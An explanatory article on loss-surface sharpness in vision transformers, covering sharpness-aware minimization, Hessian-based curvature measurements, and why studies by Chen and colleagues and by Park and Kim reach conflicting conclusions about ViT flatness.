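# Sharp Minima in Vision Transformers and the Effects of Sharpness-Aware Training

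## Background on vision transformers, loss curvature and sharpness-aware minimization

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them with self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. Researchers train it like any image classifier, by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) until the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is small on a set of labelled images. Many settings of the weights give a small loss, but they differ in how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A low-loss solution is called a sharp minimum if the loss rises quickly around it and a flat minimum if it rises slowly. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) reported in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* that ViTs end training at very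 sharp minima. They also found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, raised accuracy by several percentage points. It is less clear whether the flatness itself causes the gain.

### From patches to predictions

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by changing the transformer used in language processing as little as they could. The model splits an image into patches, so a 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector. In the base-size model, ViT-B/16, this vector also has 768 entries. The network puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It also adds a learned position embedding to every vector, because self-attention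 on its own ignores the order of its inputs.

The sequence then passes through 12 blocks of the same design. Each block starts with self-attention, which computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every vector and combines them as

softmax(qkᵀ / √D) · v,

where D is the length of the query and key vectors. The product qkᵀ scores how well each patch's query matches every other patch's key, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A patch's new vector is therefore a weighted average over the whole image, with weights that depend on the image. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations side by side in every block. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), here two fully connected layers with a nonlinearity between them, then processes each vector separately. Both parts of the block add their output to their input. After the last block, a small classifier reads the class token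 and gives a score to each class. The whole model has about 86 million weights.

ViTs are usually compared with ResNets, which are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added skip connections, so that each group of layers learns only a correction to its input. This let them train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a shifted object should give a shifted response. Such built-in assumptions are called an architecture's inductive bias, and a ViT has much less of it. Its MLPs apply the same weights to every patch, but its attention layers are global from the first block on, and it has to learn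 from data how the patches are positioned relative to one another.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) also removed attention. Its network starts from the same patches and arranges them as a table with one row per patch and one column per channel (an entry of the patch vectors). One MLP acts on each column, mixing information between positions, and another acts on each row, mixing the channels within a patch. The weights that mix positions stay fixed after training, whereas a ViT computes its mixing weights for each image. MLP-Mixer needs no position embeddings because its column-wise MLPs already depend on the order of the patches.

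### ImageNet, and why the first ViTs lagged

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images, labelled by hand in over 20,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Most research uses ImageNet-1k, a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. It comes from the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and "ImageNet" without a suffix nearly always means this subset. The larger collection, ImageNet-21k, has about 21,000 classes. Researchers use it mostly for pre-training, which means training a network on broad data before fine-tuning it on the task they care about. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) noted that people used it less than ImageNet-1k even for pre-training, which they attributed to its complexity, its poor accessibility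 and a tendency to underestimate its value.

The performance of early ViTs depended heavily on the size of the pre-training dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the same models on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, an in-house Google set of about 300 million images, then fine-tuned each one on ImageNet-1k at a resolution of 384 pixels. ViT-B/16 reached a top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct) of 77.9%, 84.0% and 84.2% respectively. The larger ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16 when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k (76.5%), but better with ImageNet-21k (85.2%) and JFT-300M (87.1%). In a second experiment, they trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M. A ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

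Their explanation was that a ResNet starts out with assumptions about images, called inductive biases, that a ViT has to learn, and that 1.3 million images are too few to learn them from. The data fit this explanation but do not isolate the cause, because ResNets and ViTs also differ in other ways, including how easily an optimizer can train them.

Image preprocessing also matters. Basic preprocessing, called "Inception-style" in the papers, consists of a random crop and a horizontal flip with probability one half. Strong augmentation changes the images much more. For this, Chen and colleagues combined mixup, which blends two images and their labels, with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions. When they used only basic preprocessing, at 224 pixels and with no other data, models with stronger inductive biases were more accurate. ResNet-152 reached 78.5%, ViT-B/16 reached 74.6%,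 and Mixer-B/16, the MLP-Mixer of the same size class, reached 66.4%.

The lag was gone by the end of 2020, when Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained a ViT with 86 million weights on ImageNet-1k alone and reached 83.1% in under three days on a single computer. Their recipe combined several strong augmentations. The four-point deficit against ResNet-152 therefore came from combining the ViT with a light training recipe, and Chen and colleagues studied curvature in that setting.

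### Measuring the curvature of the loss

For a network with only two weights, one can draw the training loss as a landscape: the weights are the coordinates on the map and the loss is the height. Real networks have millions of coordinates, but the same picture holds, and researchers speak of a loss surface. Take as an example

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(10w₁² + w₂²).

This is a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), much steeper along w₁ than along w₂. A step of 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.05 along w₁ and by 0.005 along w₂.

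The Hessian collects this information in a matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. For the bowl, the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of a Hessian are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. The largest, λ_max, is a worst-case measure because it describes only the direction where the loss curves most. For the bowl, λ_max = 10.

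The Hessian of a ViT is too large to write out. With 87 million weights, the count that Chen and colleagues give, it would have more than seven quadrillion entries. They estimated its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, by power iteration, which starts with a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian and rescales the result to unit length. The direction approaches that of greatest curvature, and the factor by which each multiplication stretches it approaches λ_max. The method works at this scale because a program can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without storing the matrix.

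Average flatness takes a different approach. It adds random Gaussian noise ε to all the weights, measures the training loss, and averages over many draws:

E[L(w + ε)].

A lower value means a flatter region. At the bottom of the bowl, with noise of standard deviation σ on each weight, the average is ½σ²(10 + 1) = 5.5σ², which depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues for a given σ. A round bowl with curvature 5.5 in both directions would have the same average, although its λ_max is little more than half as large. In a network with millions of weights, average flatness and λ_max can diverge much more, because a few very steep directions have little effect on the average loss under random noise. Average flatness also includes the loss at the unperturbed weights, so readers need to compare it with the plain training loss to see how much of it comes from the noise.

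### The flat-minima hypothesis

In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. The proposal drew on minimum description length theory, which holds that models that take fewer bits to describe tend to generalize better to unseen data. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to specify because the network still works when its weights are rounded coarsely. Flatness should also help if the loss surface for new data looks like the training surface shifted slightly, because the shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but can raise it a lot at a sharp one.

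*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known evidence linking sharp minima to worse test performance. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, and practitioners had noticed that large batches give worse test results even when the training loss is about the same. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and expressed the rise as a percentage. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, both versions got more than 99% of the training images right. The small-batch version scored 63.1% on the test set with a sharpness of about 13, and the large-batch version scored 57.8% with a sharpness of about 422. In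 the other five networks, the large-batch version was also sharper and less accurate on test data. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose sharply in a subspace of perhaps 5% of the dimensions and was fairly flat in the rest.

They suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do the same. They tested this by starting large-batch training from weights taken from different points in small-batch training. The runs that started from early weights still ended in sharp minima and generalized poorly, but those that started after enough small-batch epochs (passes through the training data) stayed in flat minima and did well on the test set.

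One result in the appendix of the same paper fits the hypothesis less well. When Keskar and colleagues heavily augmented the training images, the large-batch CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy, against 63.1% for small batches with the same augmentation. The large-batch network was no longer less accurate, but it kept most of its sharpness, which was still about 271. Keskar and colleagues described their evidence as numerical and left a proof as an open question.

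Others have since questioned the link. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the large-batch generalization gap to the small number of weight updates. As the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) summarizes the argument, the gap disappears with the right number of updates. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found small networks for which flatness provably implies good generalization, and others whose flattest solutions generalize badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the good solutions found with large datasets look sharp on the loss surface of a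 smaller dataset. The hypothesis that flat minima generalize better thus has considerable correlational support but also known exceptions.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flat minima are better, one could try to aim for them directly. Keskar and colleagues had already written down the natural objective, which is to minimize the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the weights instead of the loss at a single point. They judged it infeasible, since every step would have required solving a large optimization problem of its own. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made it practical with a cheap approximation. Their objective, leaving out an ordinary penalty on large weights, is

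min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε).

The perturbation radius ρ sets how far around the current weights the method looks. The inner maximum is the expensive part. Foret and colleagues replaced the loss near w with its linear approximation, L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent. A linear function on a ball is largest where one walks the full radius straight uphill, so

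ε = ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

This is simply the gradient rescaled to length ρ. One update then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run a forward pass (compute the predictions and the loss) and a backward pass (compute the gradient) at the current weights w.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ρ and add it to the weights, which moves them to a nearby point of higher loss.
4. Run a second forward and backward pass on the same batch at w + ε.
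5. Go back to w and hand the second gradient to the base optimizer, an ordinary update rule such as SGD or AdamW, which takes the actual step.

The second pair of passes roughly doubles the computation for each update. Because ε depends on w, the exact derivative of the approximated objective contains an additional term with second derivatives. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save time. When they restored it in a trial on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the test error got worse, and they had no explanation for this.

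For the bowl from above, L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²), the gradient is (10w₁, w₂). At the point (0.1, 1) it equals (1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent steps equally far in both directions. SAM first divides this gradient by its length, √2, and multiplies it by ρ = 0.1, which gives ε ≈ (0.071, 0.071). It then evaluates a second gradient at about (0.171, 1.071), where it is (1.71, 1.07). The gradient component along the steep direction has grown by 71%, and the one along the shallow direction by 7%.

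The loss is 0.55 at the starting point and about 0.719 at the perturbed point. The true maximum within the radius is about 0.725, so the linear approximation is close here.

In general, the second gradient is approximately the ordinary gradient plus ρ times the Hessian applied to the unit-length gradient. The added term gives each direction an extra push in proportion to its curvature. This push is the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖, so for small ρ SAM behaves roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The bowl has only one minimum and the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show how SAM favors some minima over others. The curvature of a real network's loss surface varies, and there the extra push can steer training away from steep-walled regions.

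### What Foret and colleagues showed

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples, it bounds the expected loss on new data by the worst training loss within radius ρ plus a complexity term. That term is, up to smaller corrections,

√[(k · log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/δ)) / (n − 1)],

where k is the number of weights. The theorem assumes that random noise on the weights does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. The authors expected this to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights.

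The bound is valid but guarantees very little for networks of this size. Its complexity term has the number of weights in the numerator and the number of images in the denominator. For a ViT-B/16 with 87 million weights, 1.3 million training images, and the values from Chen and colleagues' SAM run (a weight norm of 354 and ρ = 0.2), this term is about 32. The proof assumes the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Even a tighter upper bound would not show that the flatter of two networks generalizes better.

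Theory and practice also differ in that the theorem concerns one perturbation for the whole training set, whereas the algorithm computes a new one for every batch, or even for the part of a batch on each processor. In a test with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups of examples gave better networks. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than the full-dataset version in the theorem. Searching more closely for the worst point, with five gradient steps in the inner maximization instead of one, helped little and left the CIFAR-10 test error at 2.77%.

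The case for SAM therefore rests on experiments, which produced strong results. On ImageNet-1k, SAM cut the top-1 error of a ResNet-152 trained for 200 epochs from 20.3% to 18.5%. Doubling the training time to 400 epochs raised the error to 20.9% without SAM and lowered it to 18.4% with SAM. For a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, SAM reduced the error by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) from 2.2% to 1.6%. In the CIFAR comparisons, the baseline was also allowed twice as many epochs and its better score was used, so SAM's extra computation does not account for the difference.

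SAM had its largest effect on training with wrong labels. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a ResNet trained with SGD classified 26.2% of the clean test images correctly, and the same network trained with SAM classified 77.9% correctly.

They also measured the loss curvature of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, λ_max was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. So, at least in that network, SAM does what it was designed to do and finds flatter minima. It also often improves accuracy, but this does not establish that the flatter minima cause the improvement. All the networks in these experiments were convolutional.

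## Curvature measurements on ImageNet-trained models

Foret and colleagues had measured curvature in a convolutional network trained on small images. Chen and colleagues measured it in ResNet-152, ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 after training each from scratch on ImageNet with basic preprocessing. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 fit the training images more closely than ResNet-152 did, but the loss around their final weights was much steeper.

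### How the measurements work

Chen and colleagues estimated λ_max with 100 rounds of power iteration on a tenth of the ImageNet training images, about 128,000. Using a subset saves a lot of time because each round passes over every image in it. A hundred rounds is probably plenty. Each round multiplies the component along the second-steepest direction, relative to the steepest, by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the largest. Even if that ratio were 0.95, less than 1% of the component would remain after 100 rounds.

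The paper measures average flatness with 1,000 draws of random noise, enough to leave little sampling error. It does not give the size of the noise, so readers can compare the three networks but cannot convert the averages into a sum of Hessian eigenvalues.

They also plotted the loss surface in two dimensions. Starting from the trained weights w, they picked two random directions d₁ and d₂ and computed the loss L(w + a·d₁ + b·d₂) on a grid of 2,500 values of (a, b), again using a tenth of the training images. A step of fixed length disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights, so they used filter normalization (Li et al., 2018), which rescales each filter's part of the random direction to the length of that filter in the trained network. This gives the plots a rough correction for weight size that λ_max and average flatness lack. But the plots show only two random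 directions out of tens of millions and will usually miss the steepest one.

The plots show visibly narrower valleys for the ViT and the MLP-Mixer than for the ResNet, and the numbers show the same pattern. The third and sixth rows of the table are calculated from the reported values.

| | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 million | 87 million | 59 million |
| λ_max | 179.8 | 738.8 | 1644.4 |
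| λ_max relative to ResNet-152 | 1 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mean training loss after random noise | 2.39 | 6.66 | 7.78 |
| Rise due to the noise | 1.53 | 6.01 | 7.33 |

In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the eigenvalues of the ViT and the MLP-Mixer are about 4 and 9 times the ResNet's, respectively, so describing them as "orders of magnitude larger" is an overstatement. The phrase in their introduction, "almost an order of magnitude", fits the MLP-Mixer but still overstates the difference for the ViT.

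A classifier that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. If the table reports cross-entropy, as the plots do, then after noise was added the ViT did about as badly as uniform guessing and the MLP-Mixer did worse, while the ResNet still worked to some extent. This is good evidence that the ResNet tolerates random noise better than the other two. It is weaker evidence about how the ViT and the MLP-Mixer compare close to their minima, because noise that ruins both networks' predictions has moved them well outside the region where curvature describes the loss.

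### What an eigenvalue of 739 means

Near a minimum, a step of length ρ along the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½λ_maxρ². This holds if the loss is quadratic over that distance and the gradient at the starting point is close to zero. With ρ = 0.05, the estimates are:

- ResNet-152: ½ × 179.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.22
- ViT-B/16: ½ × 738.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.92
- Mixer-B/16: ½ × 1644.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.06

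A step of 0.05 in the weights would more than double the ViT's training loss, from 0.65 to about 1.57, while the ResNet's would rise from 0.86 to about 1.08. Chen and colleagues report a weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights) of 269 for the ViT, so the step changes its weights by only about 0.02% of that length.

The estimate may not hold at much larger radii. At ρ = 0.2, the radius that worked best for training ViT-B/16 with SAM, the formula gives a rise in loss of nearly 15, about twice the loss of uniform guessing. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so such a rise is possible, but the loss surface is unlikely to stay quadratic that far out. The gradient may also be nonzero, because weight decay pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. The final weights therefore need not be a minimum of the training loss alone, and a "sharp minimum" may only be a low-loss point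 near the end of a training run.

The curvature measure λ_max also depends on the scale of the weights, which is partly arbitrary. In self-attention, the scores depend on queries and keys only through their product. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes curvature along the key weights four times as large. The objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore applies directly to a ViT. The paper gives weight norms for the ViT and the MLP-Mixer but not for the ResNet, so its figures do not allow even a crude correction for scale.

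### Different recipes for different architectures

The comparison varies more than the architecture. Chen and colleagues followed the usual recipe for each family:

| | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum 0.9 | AdamW |
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Peak learning rate | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Dropout | none | 0.1 |

Both used a batch size of 4,096. Each recipe is sensible for training a good network, and they note that longer training makes almost no difference to the ResNets, but they do not report whether it changes the ResNets' curvature. The learning rates and weight decays are also not comparable across the two optimizers, and weight decay alone can change a ViT's λ_max several-fold.

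The loss function is another mismatch. They trained the ViT and the MLP-Mixer on a sigmoid loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, but plotted all the surfaces with cross-entropy, in which the classes compete for probability. Their description of the eigenvalue computation does not name a loss, but it was presumably also cross-entropy. They report that the sigmoid loss surfaces are even sharper, so plotting with cross-entropy probably does not create the gap between the architectures. The mismatch is still another reason to doubt that the gradient of the measured loss was zero.

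Some of the paper's comparisons are not confounded by the optimizer. The MLP-Mixer and the ViT were both trained with AdamW for 300 epochs, and the MLP-Mixer's λ_max was more than twice the ViT's, although the two recipes differed in regularization and learning-rate decay. When Chen and colleagues removed the softmax from the ViT's attention, its training loss fell to 0.56, λ_max rose from 738.8 to 1236.2, and accuracy dropped from 74.6% to 70.5%. Architecture therefore seems to affect curvature, at least among patch-based networks. The paper does not compare the curvature of a ViT and a ResNet trained with the same optimizer. Chen and colleagues did train a ViT-B/16 with SGD for 300 epochs, reaching 71.5% accuracy, but it is not in their curvature tables.

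The main tables also give one number per network, with no spread over random seeds. *SASSHA* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the likely spread, because it reports sharpness over repeated runs. A ResNet-32 trained with SGD on CIFAR-100 had a λ_max of 265 ± 25, and a small language model trained with AdamW had 836 ± 13. If ImageNet models vary about as little, random seeds do not explain a fourfold gap. Sharpness varied far more with other optimizers, however. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with AdaHessian, which scales each step by an estimate of the curvature, had a λ_max of 23,048 ± 29,932.

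### How much the optimizer could matter

Differences in stability could plausibly lead SGD to flatter regions than AdamW. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at every step. If λ is larger than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the region. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so weights with large gradients take small steps. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Cohen and colleagues arguing that this rescaling lets an adaptive optimizer enter sharper regions. The stability limit for such an optimizer applies to the rescaled Hessian, not to λ_max itself.

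SGD and Adam may also favor different solutions among those with equally low loss. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) studies networks with more weights than they need, trained on noisy labels. Earlier work had shown that SGD minimizes the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, in that setting. The paper proves that Adam instead minimizes the sum of the square roots of those entries. Suppose two solutions have diagonal Hessians, one with entries 5 and 5 and the other with 16 and 0. The traces are 10 and 16, so SGD favors the first solution. The sums of square roots are about 4.47 and 4, so Adam favors the second, even though its λ_max is about three times as large. The theorem does not cover a ViT trained on ImageNet, so it shows only that the optimizers can differ in this way.

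The choice of optimizer can change λ_max by far more than a factor of four. Shin and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, changing only the optimizer and tuning each one separately. λ_max was 265 with SGD, 11,992 with AdaHessian, 22,797 with Sophia-H and 436,374 with Shampoo. The last three use approximate curvature information. Accuracy fell much less, from 69.3% with SGD to 68.1%, 67.8% and 64.1%, respectively. None of these optimizers is AdamW, so the result does not show how much of the ViT's sharpness comes from its optimizer. But it does make a fourfold difference hard to attribute to the architecture when the optimizer also changed.

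The direction of the effect is also uncertain. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) reports that AdamW ended with very low Hessian eigenvalues and trace, but its test accuracy was about 4% below that of the other methods. The paper attributes this to AdamW's form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step; adding it to other optimizers had similar results. If AdamW also flattened the ViT in the ImageNet comparison, a matched experiment would show a larger gap.

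Čović and colleagues trained 64 small convolutional networks per optimizer on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate. Among networks trained with the same optimizer, those with a higher λ_max tended to have a larger gap between training and validation accuracy, with correlations from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. Across optimizers, however, λ_max varied widely without a matching change in that gap.

They also measured adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbations to the size of the weights. At a fixed learning rate, SGD solutions were slightly sharper than Adam's (2.06 against 1.93). With a decaying learning rate, Adam's were sharper (0.56 against 0.32), and the correlation within each optimizer disappeared. Chen and colleagues used decaying rates for all their networks.

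### Later measurements

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of λ_max or the Hessian trace between ViTs and ResNets trained on the full ImageNet-1k. The closest follow-up is *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the optimizer Lion and repeated the random-noise measurement on ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet, again with 1,000 draws. Under noise, the training loss rose from 0.61 to 3.74 for the model trained with AdamW, and from 0.75 to 1.37 for the model trained with Lion, which updates each weight using only the sign of a running average of gradients.

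With AdamW, noise again did far more damage than it had done to ResNet-152. But the rise was 3.13, about half of the 6.01 that Chen and colleagues found for the same architecture, optimizer and dataset. The listed learning rate, weight decay and dropout also matched. One listed difference is stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. Neither description gives the size of the noise, so part of the discrepancy could come from the measurement. The comparison within the 2023 paper is safer. Changing from AdamW to Lion, each with its own tuned settings, cut the rise from 3.13 to 0.62. This fivefold reduction is larger than the fourfold difference between the ViT and the ResNet in the original table.

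Recent work on smaller datasets gives mixed support to the idea that ViTs tend to be sharper. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) trained ten ViTs on CIFAR-10 and found them sharper than ResNets and VGGs (an older type of convolutional network) trained with the same batch size and learning rate. Using the same settings removes one of the mismatches in the ImageNet comparison, and averaging over ten networks makes it unlikely that a lucky seed explains the result. This is probably the best recent evidence for the idea, though CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images, differs greatly from ImageNet.

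*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) used many more runs, with 100 seeds each for a ResNet-110 and a ViT on CIFAR-10. It found no late-training difference in gradients or curvature that clearly matched the networks' difference in robustness. This is weak evidence against a curvature gap, because the test moved the weights by only 0.0001 in a random direction. A step of that length along the ImageNet ViT's direction of highest curvature would raise its loss by only about 0.000004, and a random direction is normally much flatter. The test also used validation loss, whose gradient need not be zero at the trained weights, so the slope could easily hide any curvature.

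*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) reports a dominant Hessian eigenvalue of 21.9 for a standard ViT on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This is far below the 738.8 from ImageNet, but it was estimated with a few rounds of power iteration on the validation loss of one small batch. For the same network, the dominant eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian that drops the network's own second derivatives, was 2,270. Because these two standard curvature estimates differ by a factor of about 100, neither can usefully be compared with the ImageNet figure. The paper uses them only to compare its own two ViT variants.

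## Measurements that point the other way

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues, finding that self-attention makes the loss surface flatter but less convex. A surface is convex where it curves upwards in every direction, and a negative Hessian eigenvalue marks a direction in which it curves downwards. Park and Kim blamed these downward directions, rather than overfitting, for the weak results of ViTs on small datasets.

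The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect a curvature measurement, so both may be right about the networks they measured.

### What Park and Kim did

The main comparison was between ResNet-50 and ViT-Ti, a very small ViT, both trained from scratch, largely on CIFAR-100. Each 32×32-pixel image was split into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels, not far from the 196 patches ViT-B/16 uses on ImageNet. The experiments also included PiT-Ti, which reduces the number of patches in stages, much as a ResNet shrinks its feature maps, and Swin-Ti, which does the same and limits attention to small windows.

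All the networks were trained in essentially the same way, for 300 epochs with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.05, and strong augmentation. The augmentation included RandAugment, mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), and Random Erasing (which blanks out a rectangle). Label smoothing also moved a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. Because the ResNet was trained with AdamW too, this comparison avoids the optimizer mismatch that weakens the ImageNet comparison.

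Park and Kim measured curvature on a tenth of the training set. They ran power iteration on batches of 16 images and recorded the five largest eigenvalues for each batch. Power iteration finds the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, so it also finds strongly negative ones. They plotted the distribution over all batches at the end of warm-up (the first five epochs, when the learning rate rises) and after epochs 100, 200 and 300.

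The ViT's eigenvalues were smaller in magnitude than the ResNet's throughout training. The ViT also had many negative eigenvalues early on, while the ResNet had only a few. Two-dimensional plots of the loss, made with the same filter normalization that Chen and colleagues used, also showed a flatter surface for the ViT.

Three further experiments on CIFAR-100 bear on the cause:

- When Park and Kim replaced some convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, the large eigenvalues shrank early in training and only a few negative ones appeared. This is better evidence about attention than the ViT–ResNet comparison, because most of the network stayed the same.
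- When they limited a ViT's attention to 5×5 neighbourhoods on an 8×8 grid of patches, it had fewer negative eigenvalues, a lower training loss and a lower test error than with global attention.
- When they fed the classifier the average of the final patch vectors instead of the class token, the negative eigenvalues became rarer and accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points.

The last two results fit the idea that non-convexity hurts training, but they do not isolate its effect. Each change also alters what the network can compute, which could improve accuracy by itself.

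Park and Kim also compared a ViT trained on all the images with one trained on 6% of them, and found that more data suppresses the negative eigenvalues. They argued that only the flattening therefore remains on large datasets such as ImageNet, because some ViTs with local attention had lower training loss and test error there than convolutional networks. However, loss and error do not measure curvature, and the claim contradicts what Chen and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

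### More heads, flatter loss

Earlier theory suggested that the size of a ViT's Hessian should shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of heads (parallel attention operations) or the number of dimensions per head. Because of memory limits, Park and Kim tested this on a ViT with half the usual depth. The average positive eigenvalue fell as m^(−0.562) when they added heads and as m^(−0.796) when they added dimensions per head. Doubling the heads therefore cut it by about 32%, close to the predicted 29%, while doubling the dimensions cut it by about 42%. The share of negative eigenvalues also fell in both cases.

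Park and Kim describe both exponents as close to the predicted −0.5, which is accurate for the heads but less accurate for the dimensions. Adding heads of a fixed size also adds weights, so the effect may come more from the width of the attention layers than from the number of heads. Either way, the trend makes the conflict with Chen and colleagues harder to explain, because ViT-B/16 has more heads than ViT-Ti and so should be flatter.

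### Do ViTs overfit small datasets?

Park and Kim did not find that ViTs overfit small datasets, although a common explanation for the models' weak results there is that they are too flexible and memorize the training images. The paper defines overfitting as a falling training loss together with a rising test error. On CIFAR-100, networks with stronger inductive biases generally had both a lower test error and a lower training loss. When Park and Kim shrank the training set, down to 2% of its size, the ViT's test error and training loss both rose. Training for longer, up to 1,200 epochs, lowered both.

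The claim depends on the training recipe, and Park and Kim themselves attribute the result at 2% to strong augmentation. They computed the training loss on augmented images. Blended images and smoothed labels keep that loss high even for a network that has memorized every original image.

One comparison in Park and Kim's appendix also looks like overfitting. ViT-S, a larger ViT, fitted the training images better than ResNet-18 (a training loss of 2.17 against 2.31) but did worse on new ones (a test error of 30.4% against 22.0%). Park and Kim concede that the design of convolutional networks "somewhat" regularizes them, but attribute most of the advantage to processing in stages, since PiT-Ti, a ViT that does this, had a training loss of 2.29 and an error of 24.1%. The same pattern appears on ImageNet with the light preprocessing of Chen and colleagues, where ViT-B/16 had both a lower training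 loss and a lower accuracy than ResNet-152. Park and Kim's result is good evidence that a ViT-Ti trained with heavy augmentation does not overfit CIFAR-100, but it does not show that ViTs in general resist overfitting.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Chen and colleagues | Park and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152 | ViT-Ti and ResNet-50 |
| Dataset | ImageNet | Largely CIFAR-100 |
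| Training images | Basic preprocessing | Strong augmentation |
| Optimizer | AdamW for the ViT, SGD for the ResNet | AdamW for both |
| Loss measured | Training loss, no weight penalty mentioned | Cross-entropy plus weight penalty |
| Images measured | Training images, no strong augmentation mentioned | Strongly augmented training images |
| Images per Hessian | About 128,000 | 16 |
| Eigenvalues reported | The largest | The top five of each batch |
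| Training stage | End | End of warm-up, then epochs 100, 200 and 300 |
| Finding | ViT sharper | ViT flatter but less convex |

The weight penalty (β/2)‖w‖² cannot reverse the order of the eigenvalues, because its Hessian is β times the identity matrix, which adds β to every eigenvalue. Park and Kim used a weight decay of β = 0.05, which adds 0.05 to every eigenvalue for both the ViT and the ResNet.

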